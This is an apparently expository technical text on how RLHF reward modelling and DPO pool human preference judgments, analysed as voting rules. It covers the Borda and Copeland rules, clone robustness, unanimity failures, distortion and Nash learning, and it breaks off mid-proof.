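When there are many possible answers, best-of-N multiplies each answer's probability by a weight that depends on its rank. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that this weight grows with the (N − 1)th power of the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher. With four draws, an answer that outscores half of the others becomes half as likely as before, and one that outscores nearly all of them becomes almost four times as likely.

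Beirami and colleagues also corrected a formula for how far best-of-N moves the policy. The expression ln N − (N − 1)/N is an upper limit on the KL divergence, but earlier papers had long treated it as the exact value. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is close to exact when the policy rarely writes the same answer twice. In that case, even 1,000 draws move the policy by only about 5.9, and the reward model can score the chosen answer above an ordinary one up to N/(N + 1) of the time.

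Best-of-N needs no training beyond the reward model, but the model must generate N answers to every question, which Rafailov and colleagues consider impractical even for moderate N. Developers can instead generate the N answers only during training and train the model to imitate the selected ones, as Meta did with Llama 2.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It runs the solution backwards. If the best policy follows from the scores, the scores can be read off from the best policy. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

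r(y) = (1/β) ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + (1/β) ln Z

The obstacle is Z, a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and Z is the same in both, so it cancels. The chance that a judge prefers a to b becomes

P(a beats b) = σ((1/β) [ln(π*(a)/π₀(a)) − ln(π*(b)/π₀(b))])

Every quantity on the right is a probability that a language model can compute. Developers replace π* with the policy they are training and minimise the same logistic loss they would have used for a reward model.

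In the earlier example, three in four judges prefer a, so the loss is smallest when the expression inside σ equals ln 3. If both answers start out equally likely, the odds in favor of a become 3 to 1 at β = 1 and 9 to 1 at β = 2, the same as with the two-stage method. DPO therefore combines judgments exactly as that method does, but without producing a table of scores.

In training, each comparison makes the model more likely to produce the preferred answer and less likely to produce the other. The adjustment is largest when the model ranks the two answers in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

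The equivalence holds for ideal policies fitted to ample data. When two answers have been compared only once, DPO's loss keeps falling as the probability of the losing answer shrinks towards zero. Unanimous results cause the same problem for reward models. Basic DPO also learns from a fixed set of answers, while with PPO the reward model scores new answers as the policy changes, including answers to prompts that nobody has labelled.

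The experimental evidence is mixed. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the main judge. DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, while PPO's did so 57% of the time. Human judges preferred DPO to PPO in 58% of direct comparisons. These models had at most six billion parameters. Xiao and colleagues cite several later studies that found DPO inferior to training with a reward model, possibly because DPO learns from fixed data that differ from what the trained policy later writes. DPO's simplicity is less disputed, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also credits it with more stable training.

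### How few judgments, how much behaviour

The experiments that established RLHF mostly tested whether a small number of comparisons could shape a large amount of behaviour.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues began with tasks whose true reward they knew but hid from the system. On eight simulated robot tasks, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward after 700 human comparisons. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the system improved substantially on most of them and matched or beat ordinary training on some, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The judges saw at most about 0.55% of the 50 million steps of play. At the US minimum wage, their time would have cost around $36 per game, and the computing cost about $25.

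The researchers then taught behaviours for which no reward existed. They gave the feedback themselves, and a one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips after 900 comparisons in less than an hour. These experiments used older relatives of PPO and had no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which was random. Instead, the researchers kept collecting fresh comparisons throughout training. When they collected all the comparisons at the beginning, one system learned to play endless rallies in Pong without trying to score.

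In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summarising text, using the KL penalty and PPO as described above. Earlier researchers had trained language models on human feedback, but those models were considerably smaller. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts. Judges preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the benefit came from the trained models writing longer summaries. With an adjustment for length, judges still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time.

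That larger model also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, though it had not been trained on any itself. The judgments had therefore influenced a kind of text that the judges never compared. But the human effort was no longer small. The data took thousands of hours to label, so the researchers could not test whether the same effort spent on writing example summaries would have worked as well.

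In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues used InstructGPT to extend the method from one task to almost any written request. Judges preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When the models were the same size, judges preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. Part of this gain came from the initial imitation stage. Judges who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The model also answered questions about code and followed some instructions in other languages, although more than 96% of its data was in English.

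In all three experiments, the reward model or the policy generalized from a few judgments to many new cases. About 40 contractors influenced how InstructGPT answered all its users. The judges' shared mistakes and the procedure's way of settling their disagreements carry over to new cases just as easily.

Practice has since diversified. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents PPO with a KL penalty as the core of RLHF, then covers AI feedback, DPO and three of DPO's successors. Researchers also keep revising PPO, as in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026). Halpern and colleagues describe methods that drop the single score and train towards an equilibrium between policies.

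The formula for the optimal policy applies to any score, whether it comes from human comparisons, a rubric or a program that checks code. But the source of the score affects how to interpret one that rewards the wrong thing. Shapira and colleagues argue that if the score comes from an automatic check, the check was specified incorrectly, because a correct one would have distinguished good answers from bad ones. If it comes from a reward model, the score may accurately reflect what the judges preferred.

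## What happens to disagreement when judgments are pooled

Suppose answer A wins three quarters of its comparisons with answer B, so a reward model scores A higher by ln 3. If the comparisons are noisy measurements of quality, this gap estimates how much better A is, and more careful judges would widen it by making fewer mistakes. More care would not change the gap if the comparisons are votes, because it would then reflect only how many judges prefer each answer. The gap also does not measure how much the quarter of judges who prefer B mind getting A.

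Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out when pooled comparisons show which option is best for judges on average. They give each judge a utility for each option, a number for how much the judge values it. If the judges' departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option, the fitted scores rank the options by average utility. Ordinary carelessness may well meet these conditions.

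When judges really disagree, often no method can guarantee the right order by average value from their comparisons. Suppose everyone values a at 0, while half the judges value b at 3 and half at −1. The average for b is 1, so b is better. In a second population, half value b at 1 and half at −3, so b averages −1 and a is better. Judges in both populations split evenly between a and b, so even unlimited comparisons would not tell the two populations apart.

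### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's input *hidden context*. It may be the judge's identity, what the judge was trying to assess, a fact only the judge knew, or a random lapse. The reward model receives only the average over these. Eight judges who always choose *a* and two who always choose *b* leave the same record as one judge who chooses *a* eight times in ten, and the Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as one inconsistent judge.

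Their example is an imaginary chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Its developer asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The students who needed the grant lose much more from this than the majority gains.

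The researchers also ran an experiment with HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Judges chose the more helpful answer in half of its comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The prompts tended to reveal which aim applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data for the opposite aim. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe and one harmful answer.

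| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, trains the reward model to output a range of scores for each answer. A wide range indicates that judgments of the answer differ across hidden contexts. When the researchers ranked answers by the bottom of the range (the 1st percentile), the better of two versions scored the harmful answer higher 13.4% of the time, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. When they ranked answers by average score, the same model scored the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time, so the improvement came from the cautious ranking. That ranking also settles disagreement, by giving any sizeable group of dissatisfied judges something close to a veto.

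### The Borda theorem

Ordinary reward models settle disagreement by a voting rule that the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. Each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Dividing an option's points by the number of voters and by the number of other options gives its *Borda score*, the probability that a randomly drawn voter prefers it to a randomly drawn other option.

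The central result assumes unlimited comparisons and a score for each option that can be set independently, with no neural network linking the scores. Under these assumptions, any finite scores that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss rank the options in the same order as their Borda scores.

The proof is short. Let w(z) be the probability of drawing option z for a comparison, and P(y, z) the share of judges who prefer y to z. An option compared with itself counts as a tie, so P(y, y) = 1/2. At the minimum, a small change in any one score leaves the loss flat. For the score of y, this happens when

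Σ w(z) P(y, z) = Σ w(z) σ(r(y) − r(z))

where both sums run over all options z. The left side is the Borda score of y. The equation is Zermelo's condition that predicted wins must match actual wins. Now define

f(t) = Σ w(z) σ(t − r(z))

The right side of the condition is f(r(y)), so every option's Borda score equals f of its fitted score. The function f is the same for all options, and it always increases with t because σ does. Ranking the options by Borda score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by fitted score.

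The equation goes back to 1929, but Halpern and colleagues point out that Zermelo and those who rediscovered it assumed that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the results. They credit Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, with the version closest to the theorem above. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the theorem for RLHF and added a penalty on large scores. The penalty extends the theorem to data where no finite scores minimise the loss without it, as when one option wins every comparison.

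The theorem describes an ideal case. A real reward model must score all answers with one set of weights, which restricts the scores it can give. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that restrictions of this kind can reverse even a unanimous preference.

### When the majority's favourite loses

With two options, the majority's choice always has the higher Borda score, but with three it may not have the highest. Suppose 60% of judges rank A first, B second and C third, while 40% rank B first, C second and A third. A beats B by 60% to 40% and beats C by the same margin. An option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, as A does here, is called a *Condorcet winner*, after the Marquis de Condorcet.

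A's Borda score, its average win rate against the other two options, is (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6. B's is (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7, because every judge prefers B to C, and C's is (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2. The fitted Bradley–Terry scores, centered at zero, are 0.62 for B, 0.31 for A and −0.93 for C.

| Pair | Judges who prefer the first | Share the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
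| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fit ranks B above A, although most judges prefer A. It has to score B far above C, so ranking A above B would put A even further above C, but only 60% of judges prefer A to C. Training then magnifies the error. If the starting policy gives the three options equally often, the optimal policy chooses B 51% of the time at a tilt strength of 1 and about 95% of the time at 10.

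*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people choose a colour. Three of them like blue best, but red gets 7 points and blue gets 6, which the paper calls counterintuitive.

This conflict cannot arise if the judges' choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, because the option with the highest score is then also the Condorcet winner, as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes. On the measurement view, the Borda theorem is therefore a problem only if the model of the errors is wrong, as it is when judges disagree in a way that no single set of scores can describe.

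### Compromise or blandness

Many people would defend choosing B, because no judge ranks it last, while 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as rewarding broad acceptance over deep support, so it tends to pick compromises and mark down polarising options. Some designers want this and have used the Borda count deliberately, as in virtual democracy, where learned models of individual voters vote on new cases.

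A more theoretical defence of the Borda count is that it reflects how strongly people feel. The 60% who prefer A to B rank them next to each other, while the 40% who prefer B place C in between. Under the Borda count, a longer distance counts as a stronger preference, so 40% times two steps outweighs 60% times one. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule for ranking three or more options can meet a short list of conditions. One of these conditions rules out inferring strength from distance, because it requires the order of A and B to depend only on how each voter orders those two. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, discusses a weaker condition from the economist Eric Maskin, under which the number of options a voter places between A and B may also count. Combined with some further conditions on equal treatment and consistency, this condition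 leaves the Borda count as the only possible rule.

But the number of options ranked between two others is a poor measure of how strongly a judge prefers one to the other. A judge may find B, C and A almost equally good and still rank B two places above A. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an option's Borda score is its average percentile in the judges' own rankings, so an option that would change a judge's life can gain no more from that judge than one that is narrowly the best. This protects the result against a few people with extreme tastes, but it is also why the low-income students lose.

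Borda can even go against both the majority and average utility. In another of their examples, 60% of judges value option a at 10 and the rest value it at 0; 90% value b at 3 and the rest value it at 1; and everyone values c at 2. Option a has the highest average utility (6, against 2.8 for b and 2 for c), and a majority prefers it to each of the others. Yet the Borda scores, with self-comparisons counted as ties, are 0.57 for a, 0.60 for b and 0.33 for c, so the modest but widely acceptable b comes first. According to Halpern and colleagues, critics of Borda complain that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

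Compromise is easier to justify when everyone must live with one outcome, such as a town's budget. A chatbot writes a separate answer for each user, so an answer that nobody hates is less valuable, unless the system cannot infer what a particular user wants.

### The options on offer

C has no chance of winning in the example, since every judge prefers B to it. Remove it, though, and A beats B by 60% to 40%. The outcome depends on how often C appears in the comparisons. If C makes up a share c of the options drawn, B's Borda score minus A's is

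0.4c − 0.1(1 − c) = 0.5c − 0.1

B therefore comes first when C makes up more than a fifth of the options, and A comes first when C makes up less, even if no judge changes an opinion.

The options compared in RLHF are mostly whatever the language model wrote, after any filtering by the developer, whereas a public process usually decides who is on an election ballot. If the model often produces one kind of bad answer, the good answers that beat that kind most reliably get higher scores. Near-duplicates of one answer can also shift the scores of others. The choice of options also affects how well the result serves people on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds that RLHF can come close to the best possible average usefulness if the compared answers are distributed like the model's own, and that some loss is unavoidable otherwise.

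### Voting on each pair first

Developers often collect several judgments on a pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the minority as noise. Halpern and colleagues explain that this changes the voting rule. Every win rate becomes either 0 or 1, so an option's Borda score becomes the share of rivals it beats by majority. Ranking options by this share is called the *Copeland rule*. In the example, A beats both rivals and scores 1, B beats only C and scores 0.5, and C scores 0, so A comes first.

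Copeland's rule always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one, but it ignores the size of each majority. A 51–49 result counts as much as a unanimous one, so a few careless judgments can decide a close contest.

Finding the majority also requires enough judges. Suppose a new panel of three randomly chosen judges votes each time a pair comes up. A then beats B on only 65% of panels, and B still leads overall, by 0.68 to 0.65. With panels of five, A leads by 0.68 to 0.66. Small panels therefore produce results between those of the Borda and Copeland rules.

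In the extreme case, each pair has a single judge. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that RLHF does respect majorities under mild assumptions, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the assumption as one judge for each comparison. Every recorded result is then unanimous, as it would be after a majority vote. But that judge may not share the view of most judges, so the conclusion that RLHF respects majorities is less reassuring than it sounds.

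### Choosing a loss to choose a rule

If fitting a reward model amounts to holding a vote, developers could choose the voting rule on purpose. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning what share of judges prefers each option in a pair, then applying a rule to those shares. The shares are enough for the Borda and Copeland rules, but not for a rule that counts first choices. For example, two judges who rank the options b, a, c and c, a, b split evenly on every pair, and so do two who rank them a, b, c and c, b, a, but a is someone's first choice only in the second case.

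Another approach builds the rule into the training loss. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe loss functions as implicit voting rules, and An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, design two new ones. Let d be the score of the option that the judge chose minus the score of the other. The losses for one comparison are:

- **Bradley–Terry:** ln(1 + e^(−d))
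- **Soft Kemeny:** 1/(1 + e^(d/τ))
- **Soft Copeland:** −tanh[k(σ(d/τ) − 1/2)] + (λ/2)d²

Here τ and k control how sharply the loss changes around d = 0, and λ is a small penalty that keeps the gaps finite.

The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgments. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps growing as the scores contradict a judgment more strongly, from 2.13 at d = −2 to 10 at d = −10. Over the same range, the soft Kemeny loss with τ = 1 rises only from 0.88 to just under 1. As τ shrinks, this loss approaches 1 for each contradicted judgment and 0 for every other, so minimising it amounts to minimising the number of contradictions. In the example, the ranking A, B, C contradicts 40% of judges on A against B and 40% on A against C, a total of 0.8. The Borda ranking B, A, C contradicts 60% and 40% on the same pairs, a total of 1.0. Kemeny therefore puts A first.

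An and colleagues prove that soft Kemeny approaches the Kemeny rule, provided the reward model can represent the right ranking. Their case for soft Copeland is weaker. They prove that the best score gap for a single pair favours the majority's choice, but the Bradley–Terry loss has that property too. A second theorem recovers Copeland's count of wins, but from the learned scores instead of the judges' votes, so it holds for any scores without ties. When k is very large and λ very small, the soft Copeland loss is close to +1 for each judgment the scores contradict and −1 for each judgment they match, so minimising it gives the Kemeny rule again. The Copeland and Kemeny rules agree when the majorities form a consistent order, but can differ when they form a cycle.

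The experiments used simulated preferences over five, seven or nine options, each with its own free score. Soft Copeland reliably found the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable, but it was sensitive to near-ties. When the researchers mixed judges with different hidden contexts, soft Kemeny always chose the Condorcet winner whenever one existed, while Bradley–Terry often did not.

They did not train a language model. Training one this way could be harder because the soft Kemeny loss is almost flat for pairs ranked in the wrong order by a wide margin, so it barely corrects them. The Bradley–Terry loss corrects those pairs most strongly. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) avoids a loss by writing the majority preferences as constraints in a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem. Any scores that satisfy the stricter of its two programmes rank a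 Condorcet winner first.

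## Fairness and consistency tests that pooled scores fail

Voting theorists compare voting rules by stating requirements, called axioms, and proving which rules meet them. Researchers have done the same for reward models. Ordinary training fails some basic requirements, and the known fixes need extra data or stronger assumptions.

### Near-duplicate answers

In the earlier example with 60% and 40% camps, A beat B, but B came first once the comparisons included C. Every judge ranked C directly below B, so C could have been a slightly worse copy of B. Language models often produce such copies, because a model that answers the same question repeatedly tends to reword the same few answers. The number of versions of each answer depends on sampling and filtering, not on what judges want.

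The result can change even if judges see no difference between the copies. Suppose 60% of judges prefer a to b, 55% prefer a to c, and 70% prefer b to c. The average win rate is 0.575 for a and 0.55 for b, so a comes first. Now add a copy of c that wins half its comparisons with the original. The averages become 0.567 for a and 0.60 for b, so b comes first. The order changes because b beats c more often than a does, and c now counts twice.

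Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turn this into a formal requirement. A training method is *robust to approximate clones* if, for any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one gives the two near-copies scores within δ of each other and changes no existing score by more than δ. This is stricter than the usual requirement in voting theory, which concerns only the winner. They prove that standard Bradley–Terry fitting fails their requirement.

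Their repair gives each answer x a weight w(x) for how unusual it is, and minimises

Loss = −Σ w(x) w(y) P(x, y) ln σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)²

where P(x, y) is the share of judges who prefer x to y, and λ sets a small penalty on large scores. The weight w(x) is the share of all possible answers that lie closer to x than to any other answer in the data. Suppose the possible answers fill a square with sides of length 1, and the data contain answers at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the last answer appears at (0.9, 1), it takes a weight of 0.395 and leaves the original with 0.025, while the other two weights hardly change. The uneven split does little harm, because the two near-copies have nearly the same win rates. If the answers are spread evenly, all weights are equal and the method reduces to the standard one.

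The proof assumes that a judge's opinion changes gradually with distance and that judges choose with some randomness, so they split almost evenly between near-copies. The A, B, C example violates this assumption because every judge picks B over C. If A gets half the weight and B and C get a quarter each, A still scores below B, with a weighted Borda score of 0.55 against 0.575 when self-comparisons count as ties.

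The guarantee also depends on how the developer measures distance. Procaccia and colleagues use the straight-line distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents texts. The developer also has to decide what range of embeddings counts as possible. Halpern and colleagues observe that, instead of finding duplicates, the developer now has to specify when two answers are close. That can be hard, because "take the tablets with food" and "take the tablets without food" differ by only a few letters but give a patient opposite instructions.

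Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of judge, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under standard training, descriptions about romance had the highest average score, but adding near-copies to the data put art first. Under weighted training, the near-copies barely changed the averages. The researchers designed this case to show the problem and say it does not indicate how often near-copies distort real data. Their theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair of answers, but judges usually see a generated answer only once. They suggest grouping similar answers and treating each group as one option.

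### Unanimous preferences

*Unanimity* requires that if every judge prefers one option to another, the preferred option must score higher. Every standard voting rule meets it, and so does Bradley–Terry fitting when each option's score can vary independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that unanimity can fail when the score is a weighted sum of features. The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and nearly every other convex loss in use.

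Their proof uses three main options with two features each. Suppose three quarters of the judges value an option at the sum of its features, and the other quarter value it at the negative of its first feature. The first group ranks the options a, b, c and the second ranks them c, b, a. Each option therefore beats the next in three of four comparisons, as in the earlier worked fit, and the best scores are again 1.51, 0.76 and 0. A feature-based model produces these scores with a weight of 0.76 on the first feature and zero on the second. The example then adds c′, a near-copy of c.

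| Option | Features | Value to the 75% | Value to the 25% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 1.51 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.76 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | about −0.008 |

Every judge prefers c′ to c, but the model scores it lower. (The full construction also includes near-copies of a and b, which keep the fit balanced.) If each option had its own independent score, training could raise the score of c′ alone. Here the score can rise only through the feature weights, which also determine every other comparison. To fit the comparisons, the gap between a and b must equal the gap between b and c. The second feature separates b from c but not a from b, so giving it weight would make the gaps unequal. Ranking c′ below c barely worsens the fit, because the two hardly differ on either feature.

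Hollender and Kraiczy show that the failure persists, even with only three judges, if the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and limits on its weights. Their proofs fix the model's size before choosing options that make it fail, so a larger model could handle any particular example. They conjecture that deeper networks and transformers of fixed size fail too.

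Hollender and Kraiczy apply the problem to training on written principles, and treat each principle as a judge. Unanimity is rare in large groups of people, but it is common with only a few principles. A violation would then mean that an answer scores higher than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

Ge and colleagues' own fix does not use a loss function. It fills the ranking from the top, taking options in order of Copeland score, and places an option in a position only if some set of feature weights can rank it there without reversing a unanimous preference. The resulting scores satisfy unanimity and *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires the ranking to match every majority preference whenever one set of scores can do so. The method is slow because the number of optimisation problems can grow with the square of the number of options. It also assumes that feature weights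 can reproduce every judge's ranking.

Two later repairs each avoid one of these drawbacks. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, from October 2026, adds a separate correction to each option's score and finds the smallest total correction that satisfies the requirements. This works for any set of judges. But each correction applies only to one known option, so developers would have to score new answers with the feature weights alone. A further version therefore chooses weights that reverse few preferences even without the corrections.

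The researchers tested the new method on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts common statements for groups. The data came from groups of five people who each ranked four statements. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit on fixed features reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences, compared with 0.4% for the new method. When majority preferences were also counted, the rates were 17.5% and 1.4%. These rates cover only the pairs used for fitting, so they do not measure how well either method would rank new statements.

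Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss and change the data. Each comparison can be drawn as an arrow from the features of one option to those of the other. If the arrows all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, a feature-weighted score trained on them satisfies unanimity, even for pairs that nobody compared. On such data, turning the model's weights towards a judge's weights always lowers that judge's loss. If the model reversed a unanimous preference, turning its weights towards all the judges' weights at once would lower every judge's loss, so the model could not have been the best fit.

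Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling. Covering every direction is harder, since it may require reweighting the data or collecting more. Pairwise majority consistency still fails, but Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is desirable here. With two camps of judges, this property would require the model to switch entirely from one camp's weights to the other's when a 49% minority grew to 51%.

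### Strength of preference

The totals do not show how strongly judges feel. An even split between two options can come from indifferent judges or from two equal camps with strong, opposite preferences. A method that uses only the totals may therefore miss an option that matters a great deal to some people.

*Distortion* measures how much this can cost. Give each judge a utility between 0 and 1 for every option, and let an option's welfare be its average utility. A method's distortion is the largest possible value, over all populations of judges, of

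best achievable welfare / welfare that the method delivers

A perfect method has a distortion of 1. In the worst case, a method with a distortion of 3 achieves only a third of the maximum welfare.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, consider judges who choose x over y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))), where u is the judge's utility and η measures how closely the judge's choices follow it. This η is separate from the tilt strength β, which the developer sets. At η = 5, a judge who values two options at 1 and 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time, while a judge who values them at 0.01 and 0 picks it 51.2% of the time. The first judge's preference is 100 times as strong but moves the probability only about 40 times as far from 50%, so averaging such choices understates strong preferences.

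This makes some loss unavoidable. Still at η = 5, let 2.5% of judges value option a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value a at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Every option then wins half its comparisons with every other. The welfare of a is about 0.025 and that of each other option is about 0.010, so a is 2.5 times as good, but nothing in the totals distinguishes it. With many options, a method would almost never find a by guessing. Gölz and colleagues prove in this way that if each judge makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

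D = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

This minimum is 1.08 at η = 1, 2.53 at η = 5 and 5.00 at η = 10. They compare it with the distortion of Bradley–Terry training and of *Nash learning from human feedback*, which uses pairwise preferences directly instead of turning them into scores.

| Method | Policy free to move | Policy kept near its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry training (RLHF or DPO) | At least about η, at most D² | Can grow exponentially with η |
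| Nash learning | D, or about η/2 | D, or about η/2 |

The approximations hold for large η. The first column also applies to leaderboards that rank language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes, so the top model could be much less useful to the average user than one ranked below it.

The exponential loss arises when judges compare answers that differ from those the policy can write. Suppose η = 10 and the policy must choose between answers a and b, but nearly all comparisons involve an excellent answer c, which the starting policy almost never produces. Nearly all judges value a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1, but one judge in 5,000 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but that one judge gives b slightly more wins against c than a has. Training therefore scores b above a and moves the policy to b, although a has about 500 times the welfare.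 This requires c to appear in the comparisons more than 20,000 times as often as a or b. The later finding that RLHF does well when the compared answers resemble the model's own suggests that such extreme losses are avoidable.

Distortion also depends on the debatable premise that a utility of 1 means the same for every judge. In the example with the 2.5% minority, 97.5% of judges consider the best option worthless. Anyone who doubts that one person's strong preference can outweigh many people's weak ones has less reason to worry about distortion.

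### What richer questions would add

Asking each judge a second question can reveal differences among judges that don't show up in the totals. An indifferent judge who sees the same pair twice gives the same answer about half the time, while a judge with a strong preference almost always repeats it. Halpern and colleagues report that when each judge's utility is a weighted sum of features, one comparison per judge cannot show which of two answers is better by an egalitarian standard. In these models, two comparisons per judge are enough, under mild conditions, to work out the whole distribution of judges' preferences.

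Developers could then pursue goals other than the highest average. Suppose one answer has a utility of 2 for every judge, and another has a utility of 3 for half the judges and 1 for the other half. Both average 2, but Nash welfare, which multiplies the utilities, favours the first answer because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

Extra answers from each judge help only if the method uses the fact that they came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that even with several comparisons per judge, the lower limit D still applies to any rule that gives little weight to an option that loses a majority vote against every other option. Bradley–Terry training and Nash learning are both such rules. To benefit from the extra answers, developers would have to record which judgments came from the same person and change how they train the model.

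Researchers could also ask judges to pick the best of three answers. This would distinguish the two pairs of judges in the earlier example. Both pairs split evenly on every comparison, but only one included a judge who ranked answer a first. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that, under suitable conditions, best-of-three choices identify essentially everything about the judges' utilities. They also mention response time, which can indicate how strongly judges feel and requires no extra effort from them.

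### Cycles and lotteries

Three judges with consistent rankings can still produce a majority cycle, as in the earlier example where a beat b, b beat c and c beat a, each by two votes to one. No set of scores can match all three results. Whichever option a developer picks, two of the three judges prefer the same alternative to it.

More detailed features can make cycles more visible. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* divides a reward model's error into a part caused by features too coarse to tell answers apart and a part caused by preferences that no scores can fit. Finer features reduce the first part but can increase the second, because they separate answers that the model previously treated as the same. In tests on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

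A *maximal lottery* resolves a cycle by choosing probabilities for the options instead of a single winner. An option drawn from the lottery must win at least as often as it loses, on average, against an option drawn from any other lottery. To find one, let the margin of x over y be the share of judges who prefer x minus the share who prefer y. Suppose a beats b by 55% to 45%, b beats c by 60% to 40%, and c beats a by 65% to 35%. The margins are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If all three options have a chance of being drawn, the lottery must break even against each of them:

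- against a: 0.3 p(c) = 0.1 p(b)
- against b: 0.1 p(a) = 0.2 p(c)
- against c: 0.2 p(b) = 0.3 p(a)

The solution is p(a) = 1/3, p(b) = 1/2 and p(c) = 1/6. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Although 60% of judges prefer b to c, Bradley–Terry training would give them equal scores here because both have an average win rate of 0.525.

The same calculation gives the best strategy for rock-paper-scissors, which is a zero-sum game because one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such games have a solution.

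A maximal lottery chooses an option with certainty if it beats every other by majority, so it always picks A in the example with A, B and C. Influence is therefore not proportional to support. When two options split the judges 51 to 49, the majority's choice gets a probability of 100%. Exact copies of an option don't affect the outcome, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however close they are. If the only options are an answer and its near-copy, the slightest majority for one gives it all the probability.

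Nash learning applies this idea to policies. Developers train a model that takes two answers and predicts how likely a judge is to prefer the first, and they do not reduce its predictions to a score for each answer. They then look for the policy π with the best result against its toughest opponent π′:

π* = argmax over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

P(π beats π′) is the chance that a judge prefers an answer from π to one from π′. Solving the full game is impossible for a language model, so in practice the policy trains against versions of itself. A KL penalty usually keeps both policies close to the starting policy.

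The proof that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion is short. The sigmoid curve lies between two straight lines, which gives

P(x beats y) − 1/2 ≤ η [W(x)/4 − ℓ W(y)], with ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η

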